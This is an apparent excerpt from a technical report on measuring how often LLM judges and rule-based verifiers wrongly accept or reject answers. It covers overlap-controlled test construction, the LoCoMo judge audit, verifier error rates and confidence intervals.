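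Janeiro and colleagues also used a simpler method that avoids part of this problem. Before asking the model for paraphrases, they had it answer the question, and they kept its answer as another version if it was correct. Such an answer responds to the question from the start, and its wording is closer to that of the answers a grader will score in practice.

### Correct responses that a grader rejected

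A strict grader's rejections are a good place to look for naturally occurring correct answers that overlap little with the reference. Xu and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model write four responses to each of over 250,000 mathematics problems. Prime Verifier, a rule-based verifier common in reinforcement learning, rejected about 226,000 responses that had a final answer in the required format. Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok 3 Mini, then regraded these responses, and about 87,000 of them (38.5%) were marked correct by both.

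Xu and colleagues checked 200 of those 87,000 by hand and found one mistake, a response that was missing part of the answer. So nearly all the responses that both models accepted were probably correct. The check did not cover the other 139,000, which may include correct responses that one or both models rejected. The prompt for the two models was also biased towards acceptance. Its instructions were to look for correct answers that a grader had wrongly rejected, and all four of its worked examples were correct. The hand check found little sign of harm from this, but a prompt with examples of both correct and incorrect answers would be safer.

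The 38.5% figure is the share of rejected responses that were correct. The abstract of *TinyV* comes close to presenting it as a false-negative rate by saying that over 38% of model-generated responses suffer from false negatives, but a false-negative rate is the share of all correct responses that the verifier rejected. If Prime Verifier had accepted 700,000 correct responses, for example, its false-negative rate would be 87,000 out of 787,000, or about 11%.

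Grok also sorted the problems by the cause of the error. The most common was ordinary language in the reference or the response, followed by formatting and then notation. This differs from Xin's audit, which started from mathematical answers and couldn't include free rewording. In one example, the question is whether a stopped clock or one that is one minute slow shows the correct time more often. The reference is "A stopped clock shows the correct time more often", and the model answered "stopped". In another, the reference is 6.46 and the response is 84/13 days, which is more exact.

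Xu and colleagues trained a small verifier on examples like these and separately built a benchmark of 250 questions whose answers are hard to verify. Each question comes with a correct answer that Prime Verifier rejected. Prime Verifier would therefore fail on all of them, but that doesn't measure its error rate on ordinary responses. The selection also favours graders whose weaknesses differ from Prime Verifier's. A fairer benchmark would draw its rejected answers from several graders and include correct responses that none of them rejected.

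Constructed rewrites can supply most of the cases for a test of mathematical answers, but a test of prose answers needs checked paraphrases. For both kinds of test, a sample of answers that graders actually rejected shows whether the test's writer has overlooked a common kind of rewrite.

### Checking that the overlap is low and the meaning unchanged

The test writer should set a limit on overlap before writing any cases. The table applies a token F1 limit of 0.25 to six candidate responses to the question "What chiefly causes ocean tides?", whose reference answer is "the gravitational pull of the Moon".

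| Candidate | Token F1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| lunar gravity | 0 | keep |
| the gravity of the Earth's natural satellite | 0.22 | keep |
| the Moon's gravity | 0.33 | too much overlap |
| the tug of the Moon | 0.57 | too much overlap |
| the Moon | 0.40 | too much overlap, and possibly too vague |
| gravity from the Moon and the Sun | 0.22 | meaning changed |

These scores ignore possessive endings. Standard code that only deletes punctuation would turn "Moon's" into "moons", find no match with "moon", and give "the Moon's gravity" a score of 0. A long answer can also score low even if it contains the whole reference. A 30-word explanation that includes all four of the reference's tokens scores only 2 × 4 / (30 + 4) = 0.24, but its recall is 1, so the writer should set a limit on recall as well.

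"Gravity from the Moon and the Sun" passes the overlap check and is true, since the Sun's gravity also contributes to the tides. But the question is about the chief cause, and this response doesn't identify which of the two it is. A prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of graders built on BERT, gives the right standard, which is that a response is correct only if its final answer is equivalent to the reference "with respect to the QUESTION". Annotators can apply this by first reading the question and the response without the reference and deciding whether the response is a complete answer, and only then comparing it with the reference. The first step would catch the paraphrase about erosion and wind. Mixing some wrong answers into the batch also helps, because annotators who expect every case to be correct may stop reading carefully.

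The same prompt tells the judge to use only the information given and no outside knowledge. A judge that took this literally could not accept "the gravity of the Earth's natural satellite", because neither the question nor the reference says that this satellite is the Moon. "Samuel Clemens" for "Mark Twain" raises the same problem. A test with aliases or descriptions therefore needs an equivalence rule that specifies what general knowledge the grader may use, and the grader's prompt has to match that rule. Otherwise the grader may reject a correct answer by following its instructions.

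## Writing wrong answers that share the reference's wording or entities

A grader that relies on shared words will accept wrong answers that look enough like the reference. To find out how often this happens, a test needs responses that the equivalence rule rejects but that reuse the reference's words, names or numbers. The test writer can build each case in this order:

1. Choose a question whose reference answer an expert has checked.
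2. Change one thing in the reference that the question depends on, and note which line of the equivalence rule the change breaks.
3. Write a correct response, the partner, with the same token F1 and about the same length.
4. Have annotators label both responses without knowing which label the writer intended.
5. Check that the style of the responses doesn't give the labels away.

Without a correct partner for each wrong answer, a grader that rejected every response would score perfectly on this part of the test. With the partner, a grader that rejects or accepts everything gets only one response in each pair right. Because the two responses have equal F1 scores, a grader that only counts shared words must give both the same verdict, so it gets one of them wrong whatever its threshold. Correct answers with low overlap can't replace the partners, because a grader could then tell right from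 wrong by rejecting whatever resembles the reference.

### Eight edits and their partners

The table gives an example of each edit, with the reference in italics. Both responses in a row have the same token F1.

| Edit | Question and reference | Wrong response | Correct partner | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another entity of the same type | What chiefly causes ocean tides? *the gravitational pull of the Moon* | the gravitational pull of the Sun | the gravitational tug of the Moon | 0.75 |
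| Swapped roles | Who beat whom in the 1974 football World Cup final? *West Germany beat the Netherlands in 1974* | The Netherlands beat West Germany in 1974 | In 1974, West Germany beat the Netherlands | 1.00 |
| Negation | Is Venus hotter than Mercury? *Venus is hotter than Mercury* | Venus is not hotter than Mercury | Venus is actually hotter than Mercury | 0.91 |
| Changed number or unit | How long is a marathon, to the nearest kilometre? *42 km* | 42 miles | 42 kilometres | 0.50 |
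| Right entities, wrong relation | How was Aristotle connected to Plato? *Aristotle was a student of Plato* | Aristotle was a brother of Plato | Aristotle was a pupil of Plato | 0.80 |
| Right topic, required fact missing | In which month and year did Amundsen reach the South Pole? *Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911* | Amundsen reached the South Pole in summer | He reached the Pole in December 1911 | 0.77 |
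| Right answer named, then rejected | What is the capital of Australia? *Canberra* | not Canberra but Sydney | not Sydney but Canberra | 0.40 |
| Several candidates together | What is the capital of Australia? *Canberra* | either Canberra or Sydney | Canberra rather than Sydney | 0.40 |

The last two pairs have a low F1 only because the reference is a single word. All four responses contain that word, so a containment rule would accept them. A test writer should therefore count a case as high-overlap if either its F1 or its recall is high.

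Near misses are also useful for checking code. Zhao and colleagues test each new comparison rule for their verifier on wrong answers that look like right ones but differ in, for example, polarity, unit or whether an interval includes its endpoint, as in (0, 5] and (0, 5). They keep the rule only if it rejects these answers or leaves the verdict to a language model.

### Making sure the wrong answer is wrong

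Any of these edits can leave an answer correct. If the question asks for any moon of Jupiter, replacing "Europa" with "Io" gives another right answer. "Norway borders Sweden" stays true if the two countries are swapped. The candidate list is wrong under Handa and Azad's prompt but correct under Ibrahim and colleagues', so it belongs only in a test where it counts as wrong.

A changed number has to fall outside the grading rule's tolerance. The judge in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which covers questions on Indian financial regulation, accepts numbers within 1% of the reference. If the reference is 500, it accepts 504 but not 506.

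Xin's audit of rule-based verifiers shows how much the size of the number can matter. One part of it submitted 1,287 answers that were off by one. Three of the four verifiers rejected them all. The fourth, the cascade, has a numerical step that accepts a response r for a reference g if

|r − g| ≤ 10⁻⁴ × |g|.

The cascade accepts an off-by-one answer whenever the reference g is at least 10,000, because the allowed difference is then at least 1. With a reference of 9,999, the allowed difference is 0.9999, so it rejects 10,000. With a reference of 10,000, the allowed difference is exactly 1, so it accepts 10,001. With a reference of one million, it would accept an answer off by 100.

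The results match this arithmetic exactly. The cascade rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers with references below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with larger ones. Its overall false-positive rate on these answers, 16.0%, is therefore the share of large references in the test. A test with only small references would have given 0%. Test writers should include references on both sides of the point where the tolerance equals the change. They also have to decide whether the off-by-one answers with large references are wrong. If the reference is 10,000, an answer of 10,001 is wrong in a counting problem but may be close enough in an estimate of a distance.

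Missing facts are harder to label than wrong ones. *A-TMA* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, had a person and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters label the same 100 answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect. They agreed on 80. Counting "partly correct" as acceptable raised agreement to 93, so 13 of the 20 disagreements were about whether an answer was fully or only partly correct. Answers that named the main entity but left out a required detail were a frequent source of disagreement. Vague answers are also easy to mark correct because they are usually true, as when an answer says only that Amundsen reached the Pole in the southern summer.

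Answers that combine right and wrong material are hard to label too. *EvalMem* (2026), which also tests memory systems, used GPT-5 mini as a judge. In an audit, the judge and human annotators disagreed on only four answers. Some of these gave the correct value along with outdated details, and others hedged and then guessed at a question that has no answer. A rule that covers only entirely right or entirely wrong answers would leave annotators to label such cases by personal preference.

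### Keeping style from revealing the label

Matching the overlap doesn't help if the wrong responses share some other feature. *TWIST* (Panda, 2026) found this in a related test of whether a system can detect that a draft message contradicts an earlier conversation. The test pairs contradicting drafts with consistent drafts that look contradictory. GPT-4o, using passages found by a simple search, flagged 97% of the contradictions but also 43% of the consistent drafts. The product of Panda's own company, MindTwin, flagged only 2% of the consistent drafts but caught just 42% of the contradictions. Reporting only its better rate would have made either system look excellent.

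Panda then showed GPT-4o the drafts without the conversation. GPT-4o still flagged 71% of the contradicting drafts and only 10% of the consistent ones that looked contradictory, so it could often guess the answer from the drafts alone. A simple word-counting classifier showed that words such as "heard" and "decided" were more common in contradicting drafts, and its balanced accuracy was 65%, where chance is 50%. A test writer can run the same classifier on the responses without the questions or references, and rewrite the pairs if it does much better than chance. But the classifier recognized only 34% of the contradicting drafts, far fewer than GPT-4o, so a low score doesn't prove that the style is neutral.

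Length can also reveal the label. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a set of 210 constructed answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims. Each claim has a distractor, a sentence of similar length on the same narrow topic that asserts something else. Answers with more correct claims still tend to have more sentences (correlation 0.63), so a judge could partly predict the right score by counting sentences.

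### The LoCoMo audit

LoCoMo is a benchmark of how well systems remember long conversations. It has ten conversations and 1,540 answerable questions, and developers of memory software commonly report scores on it from an LLM judge. In *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), Penfield Labs tested that judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, using the same prompts as published evaluations. For every question, they generated an intentionally wrong answer on the right topic. The judge accepted 62.81% of these answers, but it caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date.

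Penfield Labs doesn't make clear whether the two figures come from the same set of answers. It reports that vague answers, which had the right topic but none of the specific details, passed nearly two-thirds of the time. Only about 11% of specific errors passed. If the 1,540 answers were a mixture of the two types, specific errors could make up at most about 7% of them, since a larger share would bring the overall pass rate below 62.81%. The headline figure is therefore almost entirely a measure of how often vague answers pass.

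The post gives the details of how the answers were generated only in its published scripts, and it mentions no human check that each answer was wrong. No whole number of answers out of 1,540 gives 62.81%, so a few answers may have gone unscored, or the figure may average several runs. The audit also found 99 errors in LoCoMo's answer key, but these can't account for the result. Even if the judge had accepted the generated answers to all 99 questions, excluding those questions would lower the rate only to about 60%.

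Penfield has a commercial interest in the audit's result. G2's *Penfield Memory* page lists its memory product with a free trial and a paid plan, and Penfield acknowledged in a later post that it works on a memory project. Its rivals advertise their LoCoMo scores, so Penfield may gain if customers stop trusting those scores. The audit appears to have no published replication. Panda, whose company also sells memory software, cites the 62.8% figure and calls the audit independent, but did not rerun it.

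The judge's instructions probably explain much of the result. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) prints a LoCoMo prompt for the same model, GPT-4o mini, with instructions to be generous and accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer". The prompt's example reference is "A shell necklace", so a judge that accepts "some jewellery" is following the prompt. Most of Penfield's vague answers are correct under this rule, and the fault lies in the rule itself.

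The prompt is still in use. *EdgeMem* (2026) labels it the "Lenient Judge Prompt" and also has a strict judge. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (October 2026) averages three judgments of each answer. Averaging reduces random variation, but it can't remove leniency that comes from the prompt's instructions.

But the prompt doesn't explain why the judge rejected so many wrong names and dates, since a wrong name touches on the same topic too. One likely reason is that a wrong name contradicts the reference. A vague answer like "some jewellery" is compatible with "a shell necklace", so the judge has to detect that something is missing. GPT-4 Turbo showed the same weakness in *Judging the Judges*. This suggests that missing facts make harder cases than replaced names or dates, at least for these two older models.

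A stricter prompt might help. The LoCoMo judge prompt in *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) requires the judge to reject a response that gets the entity, event, time, relation or attribute wrong, or is too vague to be equivalent to the reference. Running both prompts on Penfield's answers would separate the effect of the instructions from that of the model.

The mix of edits in a test affects the measured false-positive rate as much as the choice of judge does. GPT-4o mini's rate would have been about 11% on a test made only of wrong names and dates, and 63% on one made only of vague answers, so test writers should report results for each kind of edit separately. Penfield's *Proposal* for a new memory benchmark requires the judge to reject more than 95% of intentionally wrong answers. GPT-4o mini would miss that target on both kinds, but a judge that accepts many vague answers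 could still reach it if the test contained few of them. Panda sets nearly the same target but avoids this problem by requiring a separate rejection rate for each of four kinds of wrong answer, though the measured rates are not yet available.

### Entity swaps, relations and negation in other tests

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) is the nearest published test of entity swaps, but it replaces the name in the reference instead of the response. Its method for choosing the new name also works for responses. A language model labels each reference answer by type, such as person or place, and a program then draws another answer of the same type at random from the dataset. In one example, "Joyce John II" replaces the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon. Random draws are quick, but a judge with some knowledge of football could reject that name without the reference. Another Italian goalkeeper would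 be harder to reject, provided he isn't also a correct answer.

The distractors in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* come closer to a test of wrong relations, because they stay on the same narrow topic but change what the sentence asserts. The judge compared each answer with a checklist instead of a single reference answer. It got 4.72% of its 1,800 verdicts on 180 answers wrong, and its totals were too high by an average of 0.46 claims per answer. That works out to about 84 claims wrongly credited and one wrongly denied. On an earlier, easier version of the test, judges from the same model family made almost no errors. The error rate on constructed cases therefore depends heavily on how hard the writer makes them, so it can't be taken as the error rate on ordinary responses.

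There seem to be no published error rates from 2025 or 2026 for negation and swapped roles when the judge is given a reference. Zhao and colleagues include reversed polarity among their near misses, but use these to decide which rules to keep. The 89% for wrong names and dates may not carry over, because a swapped-role answer contains only correct names, and a judge that checks whether the right entities are present would miss the error.

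Real responses include some wrong answers that overlap heavily with the reference, but perhaps not many. In a development set of 624 answers, Feng and colleagues found that reference-based judging wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the references were incomplete. *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of memory for images and text, found more wrong acceptances than wrong rejections. On questions that a fixed rule can check, the LLM judge accepted answers that the rule marked wrong on 5.4% of items and rejected answers that the rule marked right on 1.0%. Three systems dropped out of the top ten when the rule replaced the judge, and all three wrote long justifications. A test should therefore include fluent explanations in some of its wrong answers and in the correct answers paired with them.

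## Measuring the two error rates

A finished test contains correct and wrong responses, each with high and low overlap, and the evaluator knows the right verdict for every one. The false-negative rate (FNR) and false-positive rate (FPR) are

FNR = correct responses rejected / all correct responses

FPR = wrong responses accepted / all wrong responses.

Calculating each rate separately for high and low overlap gives four numbers, one for each cell of the two-by-two table. The *overlap gap* is an error rate where the wording misleads minus the same rate where the wording helps:

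false-negative gap = FNR at low overlap − FNR at high overlap

false-positive gap = FPR at high overlap − FPR at low overlap.

Both gaps are positive for a grader that relies on shared words and near zero for one that ignores wording, even if it makes many mistakes for other reasons. The table compares two invented graders on 100 cases per cell.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, high overlap: rejected | 4 | 13 |
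| Correct, low overlap: rejected | 22 | 13 |
| Wrong, high overlap: accepted | 18 | 10 |
| Wrong, low overlap: accepted | 2 | 10 |
| False-negative gap | 18 points | 0 |
| False-positive gap | 16 points | 0 |
| Accuracy | 88.5% | 88.5% |

Each grader makes 46 mistakes in 400 cases. Pooling the two levels of overlap gives both graders a false-negative rate of 13% and a false-positive rate of 10%, which hides the difference between them even when both rates are reported. A makes fewer mistakes than B when overlap with the reference points to the correct grade, so the gaps don't make A the worse grader, and the choice between them depends on the responses they will grade.

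### Intervals and sample size

A rate from 100 cases is only an estimate. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates for an observed rate p in n independent cases:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For A's 22 rejections in 100, it runs from about 15% to 31%. Halving the width takes about four times as many cases.

| Rejected | Cases | 95% Wilson interval |
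|---|---|---|
| 22 | 100 | 15.0% to 31.1% |
| 88 | 400 | 18.2% to 26.3% |
| 352 | 1,600 | 20.0% to 24.1% |

At this rate, a margin of five points either way requires about 260 cases. The Wilson interval keeps some width even when a grader makes no mistakes in the sample, whereas the more familiar interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), shrinks to zero width, which would imply certainty. In Xin's audit, no verifier rejected any of the 573 rewrites in one group, and the Wilson interval still extends to 0.7%.

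Each gap is less certain than it looks because it combines the uncertainty of two rates. Grader A's false-negative gap of 18 points has an interval of roughly 9 to 27, so it is clearly above zero. Grader B's gap of zero has an interval of about −9 to 9, so any effect of wording is probably smaller than nine points, but this test can't establish that there is none. An evaluator would need about 680 independent cases in each cell to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 10% and 15%.

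Breaking the rates down by type of rewrite and type of wrong answer produces many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, corrects for this across every comparison, including those the evaluator chooses not to report. It also calculates sample sizes.

### Several responses to the same question

The figures above treat all cases as independent. A well-built test includes a control and a rewrite of the same correct answer for each question, and comparing the two verdicts question by question gives a more precise estimate of the gap. Suppose A's cases come from 100 questions. A rejects both versions on 3 questions, only the rewrite on 19, and only the control on 1. The gap is (19 − 1)/100, again 18 points.

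McNemar's test uses only the 20 questions on which the verdicts differ. If rewording had no effect, the grader would be equally likely to reject the control or the rewrite on each of these questions. A split at least as uneven as 19 to 1 would then occur about four times in 100,000.

Pairing helps even more with B. If B rejects both versions on 11 questions, only the rewrite on 2, and only the control on 2, the interval for its gap narrows from about ±9 points to about ±4. The 11 shared rejections no longer add uncertainty, because whatever caused them affected both versions.

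Measuring the false-positive gap requires a different pair of responses, a high-overlap and a low-overlap wrong answer to the same question. A correct answer with the same overlap can't replace either one, because misgrading a correct answer is a false negative. A complete set therefore has four responses per question, a correct and a wrong answer at each level of overlap.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing results when comparing two language models on the same questions, and pairing works equally well for two graders on the same cases. How much it reduces the variance of the difference depends on how closely the two sets of results are correlated. For a correlation of 0.5, the paper's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but its formula gives one half.

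Writing several rewrites per question causes the opposite problem. A grader that doesn't know that Samuel Clemens was Mark Twain may reject every response that uses the name, and five such rejections are little more informative than one. If each question supplies k responses and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent cases is the total divided by

1 + (k − 1)ρ.

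*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) estimated this correlation for rule-based verifiers. GRPO is a training method that compares several responses to the same question. Across 24,998 groups of eight responses from a small Qwen model, ρ was 0.530, so eight responses gave only as much information as 1.70 independent ones. The correlation ranged from about zero for answers with units to 0.685 for square roots. Xin notes that some of it may come from question difficulty rather than answer format, but that would not change the loss of precision.

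With that correlation, 100 rewrites made from 20 questions would provide about as much information as 32 independent cases, and the interval for a 22% rejection rate would widen to about 11–39%. Miller found a similar effect on MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Accounting for the repeated questions nearly doubled the standard error, from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

One remedy is to resample whole questions, with all their responses, and recalculate the rates each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this because it tests several paraphrases of each question. But *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that such bootstrap intervals perform poorly on tests with few questions, as do intervals that assume a normal distribution. For a small test, it is simpler to put only one response per question in each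 cell and use the Wilson interval for each rate. Adding new questions usually helps more than adding rewrites of the same ones.

### Choosing the overlap measure and the bands

The overlap measure should match the shortcut the evaluator suspects the grader of using. Token F1 suits short descriptive answers, and recall suits long ones. When the answer depends on a name or number, both measures may be inadequate, as four responses to the tides question show. The reference answer is "the gravitational pull of the Moon".

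| Response | Label | Token F1 | Mentions the Moon by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| the gravitational pull of the Sun | wrong | 0.75 | no |
| the Moon's magnetic field | wrong | 0.29 | yes |
| the gravitational pull of Earth's satellite | correct | 0.67 | no |
| the Moon's gravity | correct | 0.33 | yes |

A grader that accepts any response containing the word "Moon" wrongly accepts the response about the magnetic field and wrongly rejects the one about Earth's satellite. If the evaluator splits these responses at an F1 of 0.5, the wrongly accepted response has low overlap and the wrongly rejected one has high overlap. The wording should have helped the grader in both cases, so both gaps are −100 points. Splitting by whether the name appears gives two gaps of +100. Judged by F1 alone, this grader would therefore seem immune to surface overlap, although a single shared word determines all its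 verdicts.

The evaluator should record entity overlap separately, as the share of the reference's names and numbers that appear in the response. Only the same string should count as a match, because the purpose is to measure what a grader could match without knowing, for example, that "Earth's satellite" refers to the Moon. Splitting cases by high and low entity overlap, as well as by high and low word overlap, doubles the number of cells. If there are too few cases to fill them, the evaluator can use entity overlap for questions about names and numbers and word overlap for the rest.

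Like the equivalence rule, the boundaries between bands should be set before the grader runs. A test meant only to show whether wording matters can use widely separated bands, such as F1 up to 0.25 and F1 of at least 0.5. But a test used to predict error rates on real responses must also include cases that fall between those bands. Publishing each case's overlap score lets readers check whether the gap remains with a different boundary.

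The effect of answer type can be confused with the effect of overlap. Xin found that the string normalizer rejected 35.1% of equivalent rewrites involving square roots but 4.4% of those that changed whitespace or punctuation. If most low-overlap cases contained square roots, part of the gap in error rates between overlap bands would reflect notation that the verifier can't handle. Each band should contain a similar mix of answer types, or the report should give the rates for each type separately.

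### From test rates to expected rates

A stress test contains far more misleading wording than ordinary responses do, so its overall error rate isn't a forecast. To get one, the evaluator weights the rate in each band by the share of real responses that fall there:

expected FNR = w × FNR at high overlap + (1 − w) × FNR at low overlap,

where w is the share of real *correct* responses with high overlap. If w is 90%, A's expected false-negative rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 22% = 5.8%. If w is 50%, it is 13%. B's rate is 13% in both situations, so A rejects fewer correct answers than B until more than half of them are phrased unlike the reference.

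The false-positive rate needs its own weights, from real *wrong* responses. If 30% of those have high overlap, A's expected rate is 0.3 × 18% + 0.7 × 2% = 6.8%. Estimating both sets of weights requires a human-labeled sample of real responses. The grader's error rates on that sample should roughly match the forecast. If they don't, the constructed cases probably differ from real ones in some way besides overlap. One likely difference is the mix of wrong answers, which affects the error rate because a judge such as GPT-4o mini can accept most vague answers but few wrong names.

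The rarest overlap band contributes least to the forecast's uncertainty. When 90% of correct answers have high overlap, A's forecast of 5.8% has a margin of about 3.6 points, and 95% of the variance comes from the high-overlap band. Adding more low-overlap cases would make the estimate of the gap between the error rates more precise but would barely reduce the forecast's margin.

Simulation can combine all of these uncertainties in one interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for GPT-5.4, which classified pairs of reviewers' comments as similar or not. In a labelled set, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resampled the 82 papers under review, drew new values for the model's two accuracy rates, and recalculated the share of similar pairs. The middle 95% of the results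 formed the interval. For a grader, each round would redraw the rate in every band and resample the real responses that determine the weights. If a cell has no errors, the simulation would draw zero every time, so the evaluator should first add one error and one correct verdict to it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make this adjustment in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* when they calculate their intervals.

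### Why the rates may not carry over

Lee and colleagues show that an evaluator can reuse error rates measured on one set of responses for another set, even if the share of correct responses differs, as long as the grader's chance of error depends only on whether a response is correct. An overlap gap violates this assumption because the error rates then also depend on wording. Weighting by band corrects for a change in wording, but only if the rates within each band stay the same.

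A grader's error rates may not carry over from one model's answers to another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested a Gemma judge on biology answers from two language models. One minus the sum of the judge's two error rates was 0.181 on one model's answers and 0.528 on the other's. On mathematics, the figures were nearly equal, at 0.642 and 0.671. In one of the biology comparisons, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates reversed their order with apparent confidence. Fiedler didn't sort the answers by overlap, so the difference may be unrelated to wording. Still, an evaluator should check a grader on responses from the model it will grade.

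The policy keeps changing during training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, recommends reporting both error rates, with an interval, on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training. The evaluator should remeasure those responses' overlap with the reference at the same time. If the policy moves towards phrasing unlike the reference, grader A's false-negative rate rises even though the grader hasn't changed.

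### How many acceptances are right

People who use a grader's verdicts often want to know how likely an accepted response is to be correct. This is the grader's precision (a different quantity from the token precision in F1), and it depends on the share s of responses that are correct:

precision = s(1 − FNR) / [s(1 − FNR) + (1 − s)FPR].

Suppose 20% of responses are correct, and high and low overlap are equally common among both correct and wrong ones. Out of 1,000 responses, A accepts 174 of the 200 correct ones and 80 of the 800 wrong ones. Its precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, is 174 out of 254, or 68.5%, although its accuracy on the test was 88.5%. With the same error rates, precision would be 90% if half the responses were correct and 31% if only 5% were.

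B also has a precision of 68.5% here. If all the wrong responses had high overlap with the reference, A would accept 144 of them and its precision would fall to 55%, while B's would stay at 68.5%.

The share of responses that a grader accepts is also a biased estimate of the share that are correct. Grader A accepts 25.4% of these responses, although only 20% are correct. An evaluator can correct for this by subtracting the false-positive rate from the acceptance rate and dividing by one minus the sum of the two error rates, which gives (0.254 − 0.10)/0.77 = 20%. Lee and colleagues adapt this standard correction for LLM judges. With these error rates, the uncorrected score is too high when fewer than about 43% of responses are correct and too low when more are.

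Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed number of human labels between correct and wrong responses to get a precise corrected score. For A, their approximation gives about 2.6 wrong responses for every correct one, because most of the responses A will grade are wrong. A test of the overlap gaps instead needs roughly equal numbers in all four cells.

### Missing verdicts

Crashes, timeouts and other missing verdicts should be counted separately, as in Xin's audit. Suppose a grader receives 100 correct responses, rejects 12 and returns no verdict for 10. It rejects 13.3% of the 90 responses it judges, but if the training code gives no reward when a verdict is missing, 22% of the correct responses go unrewarded, and the report should include both figures.

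Missing verdicts can also make comparisons between graders meaningless. In the study of correlated errors, Xin compared several graders with human labels on 5,556 responses. A checker that reads only plain numbers gave a verdict on only 30.9% of the responses and was 98.2% accurate on those. Exact match gave a verdict on every response and was 75.9% accurate. A fair comparison would use only the responses that both judged.

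### Repeated runs

An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same response. Running it five times on 100 cases produces 500 verdicts but still only 100 cases, so using 500 as the sample size in the Wilson formula would make the interval too narrow. Miller advises averaging repeated answers to each question before calculating the standard error across questions, and the same method applies to repeated verdicts. In an example where question difficulty is evenly spread, two runs reduce the variance by a third and four by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

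The test should use the judge as it will run in practice. Miller advises against lowering a model's sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, just to get steadier results, because this can change the average score. A majority vote also has different error rates from a single run. If a single run rejects a particular correct response 30% of the time, the majority of three independent runs rejects it 21.6% of the time, but if the single-run rate is 70%, the majority rate rises to 78.4%.

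### Errors in the labels

Wrong labels can create an overlap gap where none exists. Let e be the share of responses labelled correct that are really wrong. The measured false-negative rate is then

(1 − e) × FNR + e × (1 − FPR),

because the grader is usually right to reject the mislabelled responses. Suppose 5% of the low-overlap "correct" answers in A's test had changed meaning during rewriting, and A accepts 2% of such answers. A measured rate of 22% would then correspond to a true rate of 18%. If the high-overlap controls had no labelling errors, the gap would be 14 points instead of 18. Because rewriting is more likely to change the meaning than light editing is, this bias will usually exaggerate the false-negative gap.

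Correct answers labelled wrong inflate the false-positive rate in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 16.4% of the model answers labelled wrong were correct, because the references were incomplete or the equivalence check failed. A perfect grader would appear to have a false-positive rate of 16.4% on those answers.

Anyone rechecking the labels should include a random sample of those the grader agrees with, because reviewing only the disagreements can only make the grader look better. This applies even when the annotators agree perfectly with each other. Xin's two annotators agreed on all 200 responses they both labelled, but Xin considers this unusual for judgements of equivalence and wants to see it repeated in a larger, blinded study.

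## What the tests have found about current verifiers

Few published tests report both a verifier's false-negative rate and its false-positive rate. Most report accuracy, or precision and recall. Recall is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, so the false-negative rate is one minus recall. Calculating the false-positive rate from precision and recall also requires the share of responses that are correct.

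### Fixed rules

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based verifiers that developers use in training: Hugging Face's math-verify and the checkers from two other open-source projects, Qwen-Math and Verl. They drew questions from four mathematics datasets, collected 8,000 responses from four language models, and had GPT-4o label the responses. On 1,000 of these responses, the agreement between GPT-4o's labels and human labels had a kappa of 0.93.

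When the rules graded responses from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, over 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. But they accepted only 86% of the correct responses on average, and only 78% on Skywork-OR1, one of the harder datasets. The rules missed equivalences that take some context to recognize, such as 90° for 0.5π in a geometry problem or "180 minutes" for "3 hours".

A verifier can have 99% precision and still accept a noticeable share of wrong responses. If it accepts 86% of correct responses and half of all responses are correct, 99% precision means that it accepts 0.9% of the wrong ones, but this rises to 7.8% if 90% of all responses are correct. The rules probably do produce few false positives, but high precision on a strong model's output is weak evidence of that.

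Rule-based verifiers had lower recall on responses from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to difficult questions that only these models can answer, and whose answers the rules tend to misjudge. Recall was also much lower outside mathematics. On WebInstruct-Verified, a set of general science questions, math-verify accepted only 47% of correct responses, and Gupta and Joshi give a range of 35% to 58% for rule-based verifiers on such questions. A developer who takes a verifier from mathematics to science without retesting it could therefore fail to reward about half of the policy's correct answers.

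*BERT-as-a-Judge* measured the same problem on 15 tasks, with responses from 36 language models. The prompt included an instruction to finish with "Final answer:" and the answer. Code extracted that answer and compared it with the reference, using exact match for multiple-choice questions, math-verify for mathematics, and ROUGE-L for questions about a passage. ROUGE-L scores the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The correctness labels came from a language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, which agreed with 97.5% of 3,212 human annotations. The table shows how often three graders matched these labels.

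| Task | Extraction and matching | Qwen-3 14B as judge | Trained BERT-style grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 88.1% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 68.0% | 95.3% | 93.5% |
| SQuAD-v2 (passage) | 72.3% | 81.1% | 89.3% |
| CoQA (passage) | 67.0% | 80.9% | 88.2% |
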